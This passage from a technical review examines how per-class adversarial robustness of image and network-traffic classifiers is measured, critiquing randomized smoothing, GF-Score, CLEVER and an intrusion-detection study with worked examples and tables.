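A more serious limitation for comparing classes is that the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, whose predictions can differ from those of the original network. Suppose images are single numbers, and the network labels those between −1 and 1 as A and all others as B. With noise of standard deviation 1, an image at 0 lands in A's region 68% of the time, so the smoothed classifier labels it A. With a standard deviation of 1.5, it lands there only 49.5% of the time. Images farther from 0 land there even less often, so the smoothed classifier labels every image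 B.

Real datasets show a milder version of this. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) found that class accuracies became more unequal as the noise increased, even as certified distances grew. Smoothing can therefore create part of the class gap it is used to measure. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) tries to reduce the gap in smoothed classifiers. It derives a bound on their worst-class error and adds a training penalty based on their confusion matrix.

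Nanda and colleagues first compared smoothing with the exact distances in logistic regression. The two agreed on 101 of the 151 groups, or 67%, fewer than for the attacks. On neural networks, smoothing agreed with the two attacks as follows:

| Dataset | With DeepFool | With Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| Adience (faces) | 83% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75% | 77% |
| UTKFace (faces) | 74% | 73% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 families | 66% | 67% |
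| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 54% | 54% |

On CIFAR-100, the agreement is barely better than chance. Many of its 100 classes may be so close to average that a small error changes the answer. Nanda and colleagues warn against giving the comparison much weight, because the attacks test the original network while smoothing tests a modified one.

### Differences between groups of people

UTKFace contains about 23,700 photographs of faces, and the networks had to assign each to one of five age groups. Nanda and colleagues note that predicting age from a face is a flawed task and use it only as an illustration. The attacks and smoothing gave largely similar patterns. Every network was less robust on people aged 40 to 60 and on faces labelled black, and more robust on children under 15 and on faces labelled Asian. For people aged 15 to 25 and over 60, robustness was higher than for the rest in some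 networks and lower in others. In Adience, robustness hardly differed by gender.

After one pass through the training data, over 80% of the comparisons already showed a difference in the same direction as at the end of training. On UTKFace, the five networks pretrained on ImageNet showed differences after that first pass, while a network trained from scratch showed almost none. Nanda and colleagues conclude that networks inherit bias from earlier training. That may be right, but a pretrained network has also learned more about faces after one pass than one trained from scratch, so faster learning could produce the same result.

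### When a ranking of classes is proved

An upper and a lower limit together give an interval for each class. Certificates supply the lower end and an attack the upper end, as in this invented example for one network:

| Class | Certified | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 10% | 22% |
| Dog | 18% | 34% |
| Car | 45% | 66% |

Cars are certainly more robust than cats and dogs on these test images, because at least 45% of the cars are robust, compared with at most 34% of the dogs and 22% of the cats. Dogs score higher than cats by 12 points under the attack and 8 points under the certificates, but the order of these two classes is unproved because their intervals overlap between 18% and 22%. For example, the true figures could be 21% for cats and 19% for dogs.

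Proving that dogs are more robust than cats requires a stronger attack on cats or better certificates for dogs. An attack that lowered the cat figure to 17% would be enough, but no stronger attack on dogs could prove it.

The intervals also limit the gap between the strongest and weakest classes. The strongest class has a robust accuracy of at least 45% and the weakest at most 22%, so the gap is at least 23 points. It is at most 56 points, the highest upper limit minus the lowest lower limit. Accuracy under attack alone would give a gap of 44 points, with no indication of how wrong that figure might be.

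The lower and upper limits must apply to the same network, at the same budget and in the same norm. Nanda and colleagues' limits do not meet this condition, because the lower limit applies to the smoothed classifier and the upper limit to the original. Attacking the smoothed classifier would fix this, but the resulting interval would describe only that classifier.

Other certificates apply to the original network. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) describes their purpose as narrowing the interval around the true robust accuracy by improving the proof for each image. Complete methods can determine whether each image is robust, which gives the exact robust accuracy, but in the worst case their running time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

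### What GF-Score measures

*GF-Score*, from April 2026, offers a much cheaper way to score each class. It needs no attack and no noisy copies, only the network's ordinary output on each image. The score of an image x with true class y is

g(x) = √(π/2) · max(p(y) − highest p of a wrong class, 0)

A class's score is the average of g over its images. The values p lie between 0 and 1. For ImageNet they come from softmax, and for CIFAR-10 they come from the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), applied to each score z separately. The cat from the first section, with scores of 2.0, 1.0 and −1.0, gets g = 0.56 with softmax but only 0.19 with the sigmoid.

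The study covers 22 robust models, 17 for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. Cat was the weakest class in 13 of the CIFAR-10 models and dog in the other four, although in one of those four the two classes have the same printed score, 0.031.

By the paper's formula, each class score could be off by 0.069 with 1,000 images per class, so the intervals of two classes overlap unless their scores differ by about 0.138. In all 17 models, the weakest class scored at most 0.118 below the next, so the formula can't establish with certainty which class is weakest in any of them. The formula is cautious, though, and the true errors are probably smaller.

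The paper calls its class scores certified lower bounds on the Euclidean distance to the decision boundary. It takes this guarantee from *GREAT Score*, which averages the same quantity over generated images. The proof in *GREAT Score* starts from a valid rule. If the true class leads by some gap, and that gap can shrink by at most L (the Lipschitz constant) per unit of distance, then no change shorter than gap/L can alter the prediction.

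Li and colleagues use √(2/π), or about 0.80, for L. This value holds for a function with outputs between 0 and 1 that has been averaged over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier under test is not averaged this way, so its output can be much steeper. The Gaussian noise in the proof is the random input from which the generator makes a picture, and it does not smooth the classifier's response to changes in the picture.

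The guarantee fails for a classifier whose input is a single pixel x. Its two scores are k(x − 0.5) and −k(x − 0.5), so the boundary is at x = 0.5 for any positive k. An image at x = 0.6 is 0.1 from the boundary. With k = 10 and softmax, the gap between the two probabilities is 0.76 and g is 0.95, more than nine times the true distance. Increasing k brings g closer to its maximum of 1.25, but the true distance remains 0.1.

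Li and colleagues compared their scores with distances found by the Carlini-Wagner attack. The scores were lower on all 20 images they plotted and, on average, in all 17 models. But those distances are only upper limits on the true distance, so a score below them may still exceed it. The class scores are better understood as average confidence margins, which cannot serve as the lower end of an interval. A low score for cats may partly reflect flat probabilities, which Tian and colleagues also found for cats.

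Confidence margins can still carry some information about robustness. Li and colleagues scored six online services that guess gender from a face, and all six had lower scores on faces with glasses than on faces without. They checked one service, DeepFace, with a black-box attack:

| Group | Accuracy under attack | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Without glasses | 89.0% | 0.969 |
| Old | 84.4% | 0.979 |
| Young | 72.6% | 0.774 |
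| With glasses | 65.8% | 0.763 |

The score correctly identifies the two weaker groups but reverses the order of the two stronger ones. The groups overlap, since an old person may wear glasses, and four groups on one service are a limited test of the score.

On ImageNet, two of the five models scored 0.000 on one class, "velvet", which *GF-Score* mislabels as viaduct. These models must have failed on nearly every picture of velvet before any attack, because g is zero only when the network gives a wrong answer or the top two classes tie. *GF-Score* instead presents the class as one without certified robustness.

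### Whether more robust models are more unequal

The claim in *GF-Score* that more robust models are more unequal rests on the range, the highest class score minus the lowest. The same table also gives a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality borrowed from economics. It divides the average difference between two class scores by twice the average score, so multiplying every class score by the same factor leaves it unchanged. These are five of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, with the last column calculated from their class scores:

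| Model | Average score | Range | Gini | Strongest class / weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu2020 | 0.105 | 0.111 | 0.194 | 3.4 |
| Engstrom2019 | 0.126 | 0.234 | 0.327 | 10.8 |
| Rebuffi_R18 | 0.302 | 0.326 | 0.193 | 3.7 |
| Augustin2020 | 0.488 | 0.435 | 0.142 | 3.0 |
| Augustin_WRN_ext | 0.526 | 0.319 | 0.105 | 2.0 |

Wu2020 has the smallest range of class scores, mainly because all of its scores are small. The paper calls it the fairest model because of that range, but its strongest class scores 3.4 times as high as its weakest, compared with a ratio of 2 in the last model.

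Across all 17 models, the average score has a rank correlation of about +0.90 with the range and about −0.81 with the Gini coefficient. Using accuracy under AutoAttack as the measure of robustness instead gives weaker correlations with the same signs, about +0.60 and −0.67. Absolute differences between classes grow with robustness while relative differences mostly shrink, as Croce and colleagues had found with accuracy under attack, so the claim that robust models are more unequal holds only for absolute differences.

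*GF-Score* also adjusts its scores with a temperature. Li and colleagues chose theirs by comparing models under the Carlini-Wagner attack. To avoid using attacks, *GF-Score* chooses the temperature at which the ranking of models by score best matches their ranking by clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, this raised the correlation with the RobustBench ranking from 0.66 to 0.87, close to the 0.90 Li and colleagues got using the attack.

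The method assumes that more robust models also have higher clean accuracy. *GF-Score* cites *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* in support, although its introduction cites the same work for a tension between the two. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, as it did for Mądry and colleagues. The assumption may hold among similar robust models, and *GF-Score* limits its claim to one family of defences. If an undefended network with excellent clean accuracy were added to the comparison, the procedure would favour a temperature that ranks it near the top.

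### CLEVER and a study of intrusion detection

An older method, CLEVER, estimates L, the network's maximum slope near an image, separately for each image instead of assuming a value. It samples the network's gradients at random points near the image and estimates L from the largest ones. If the true class leads by 1.0 and the estimate of L is 2, the boundary should be at least 0.5 away. But if the samples miss a narrow region where the slope is 20, the boundary could be as close as 0.05.

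Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that CLEVER only estimates a lower limit, so its result may not be one. He showed that gradient masking can make the estimate too high, just as it can make attacks overstate robustness. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replied that the method uses raw scores, which avoids one cause of vanishing gradients, and samples enough points that it will probably escape a masked region. This doesn't resolve Goodfellow's main objection, because escape is not guaranteed.

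In June 2026, Raj, Bastian and colleagues reported FGSM, PGD and what they call "CLEVER" scores for each of 12 classes of network traffic, one harmless and 11 kinds of attack, in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. Their "CLEVER" score is the average distance between 100 records of the same class. The calculation never uses the classifier, so every classifier would get the same score.

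Raj and colleagues argue that a tightly clustered class lies closer to the decision boundary, but a tight cluster can be far from every other class and a spread-out one can overlap its neighbours. They report scores below 1.5 for reconnaissance attacks such as port scans and above 8 for password guessing, which was also much more robust to attack. This match between score and robustness may be a coincidence. Their second measure, "perturbability", is not an independent check, because it is the same average distance computed over all records of the class.

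The results of the actual attacks are more useful. Raj and colleagues tested a network they describe as convolutional, although its layers are fully connected, as well as a recurrent network and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. A forest has no gradients, so they attacked it with records prepared on the first network. Accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Model | No attack | FGSM, 0.01 | PGD, 0.01 | FGSM, 0.1 | PGD, 0.1 |
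|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Convolutional" | 99.1 | 95.5 | 85.4 | 49.5 | 28.7 |
| Recurrent | 99.4 | 85.0 | 68.6 | 51.3 | 29.6 |
| Random forest | 100.0 | 26.8 | 26.9 | 26.6 | 28.0 |

Under both attacks, the first neural network is far more accurate than the recurrent one at a budget of 0.01 but slightly less accurate at 0.1.

The paper gives exact figures for each class only without an attack and shows the attacked results in charts. The forest's overall scores suggest that under attack it may have labelled nearly everything harmless, missing nearly every intrusion while remaining correct on harmless traffic. Harmless traffic makes up 26.9% of the test records, so a model that labelled everything harmless would have 26.9% accuracy and an average F-score, weighted by class size, of 0.114. The forest's F-scores were between 0.112 and 0.118 in every test except PGD at 0.1. Raj and colleagues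 write that its classification of harmless traffic failed almost completely, which is hard to reconcile with those scores.

They also conclude that rare classes became undetectable under adversarial attack. One of their two examples is ARP spoofing, in which an intruder impersonates another device on the network. But the test data contain only one ARP spoofing record, and all three models had F-scores below 0.1 for that class before any adversarial attack.
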